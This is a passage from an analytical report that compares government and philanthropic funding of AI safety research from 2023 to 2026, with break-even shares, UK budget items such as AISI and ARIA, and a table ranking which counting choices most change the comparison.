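| 2026, forecast | 1,400 to 1,780 | 103 to 113 | 5,050 | 25% to 33% | 27% to 34% |

ARIA's and NSF's narrow programmes are not in I. Including them would lower the share by at most about 0.7 percentage points.

If ETO's 2% is applied to public grants in 2023, governments would have given at least as much as donors. But if only a tenth of the papers ETO counts fit the narrow definition, the share would be 0.2%, and donors would have given more. The rise between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to the switch to the donor's own figures. The later increases are mostly due to larger commitments.

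By 2025, neither 2% nor 5% of American grants would be enough, but the choice of B can still change the result. With CSIS's lower figure of $3.3 billion, the break-even share for 2025 is 9% to 14%. If world spending is two and a half times the American grants, the share falls to between 2.4% and 3.5%. That range lies between ETO's 2% and 5%, so the broad-sense result for 2025 is unclear.

In October 2024 the British minister Feryal Clark said, in an answer republished by Parallel Parliament, that UK Research and Innovation had allocated over £1 billion to AI research, including doctoral training and programmes called Responsible AI UK and BRAID. She didn't say how many years this covered, and it includes AI research of every kind. If it covered five years, it would add about $250 million a year, or 5% of the American grants, to B and lower every break-even share only slightly.

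### The 2026 forecasts

For the forecasts for 2026 to be right, about a quarter to a third of American federal AI grants would have to count as AI safety. A reasonable definition would probably not include that much, since health projects alone receive 42% of the grants. Even if Coefficient Giving's commitments are spread over two years, the required share is still at least 19%.

Most of the uncertainty is on the donors' side. AISI's planned budget could also change because Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT, the department that set it. Computer Weekly reported that House of Lords member Lionel Tarassenko expected the replacement department to need 12 months to get going and asked for reassurance about AISI. Even if AISI's budget doubled or disappeared, the break-even share would move by less than two percentage points.

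Counting Britain's whole AI security package would have a larger effect. techUK lists four items that add up to £415 million:

- £165 million for biosecurity
- £120 million for AISI
- £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities
- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presents the package as protection against "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", which is much broader than AI safety in the narrow sense. On the very generous assumption that all £415 million is spent in 2026 and all of it counts, the low estimate of the break-even share falls from 25% to 14%. To match that scope, the donors' total would also have to include Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants, more than $150 million so far in 2026, which would raise the share to 17%.

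### Which choices matter most

The table ranks the choices by the most each one changes the comparison in a single year. Each amount comes from the year in which that choice can be tested best.

| Choice | Effect, $ million | Year tested | Can it change the leader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of public programmes | 100 to 630 | 2024 | Yes |
| Scope of the largest donor's giving | 140 | 2024 | Yes |
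| Annualising | 78 to 93 | 2023 | Yes |
| Evaluation budgets | Up to 48 | 2024 | Unlikely |
| Crediting of joint programmes | Under 10 | 2025 | No, unless the totals are almost equal |
| Exchange rates | About 8 | 2025 | No, unless the totals are almost equal |

Either of the first two can have the larger effect. Counting 2% of American grants adds about $100 million to the public total, less than the $140 million difference between the two figures for Open Philanthropy. Counting 5% of a worldwide estimate adds far more. A reader who wants to know who pays for work on severe risks can ignore most of the money counted under the broad definition, so the scope of the Open Philanthropy figure matters most.

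Annualising matters most for 2023. Counting all of the taskforce's £100 million in that year adds $78 million to $93 million to the public side and puts governments clearly ahead of the donors in the table. Spreading Coefficient Giving's commitments over two years changes the 2025 comparison by a similar amount, $91 million, but donors remain far ahead.

Whether evaluations are counted matters less than the debate about whether testing is research might suggest. Excluding them lowers the institutes' 2024 total by $24 million to $73 million, but it also lowers Open Philanthropy's by about $25 million. In the 2024 column that uses the donor's own figures, the leader changes between the second and third definitions because of fieldbuilding, security and policy grants. If evaluations are included and those grants are left out, governments probably still lead.

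Splitting the Alignment Project's funding between its backers reassigns less than $10 million a year when the grants are spread over two or three years. Using an exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound for 2025 instead of $1.34 would lower the dollar value of AISI's budget by about $6 million and that of ARIA's programme by up to $2 million.
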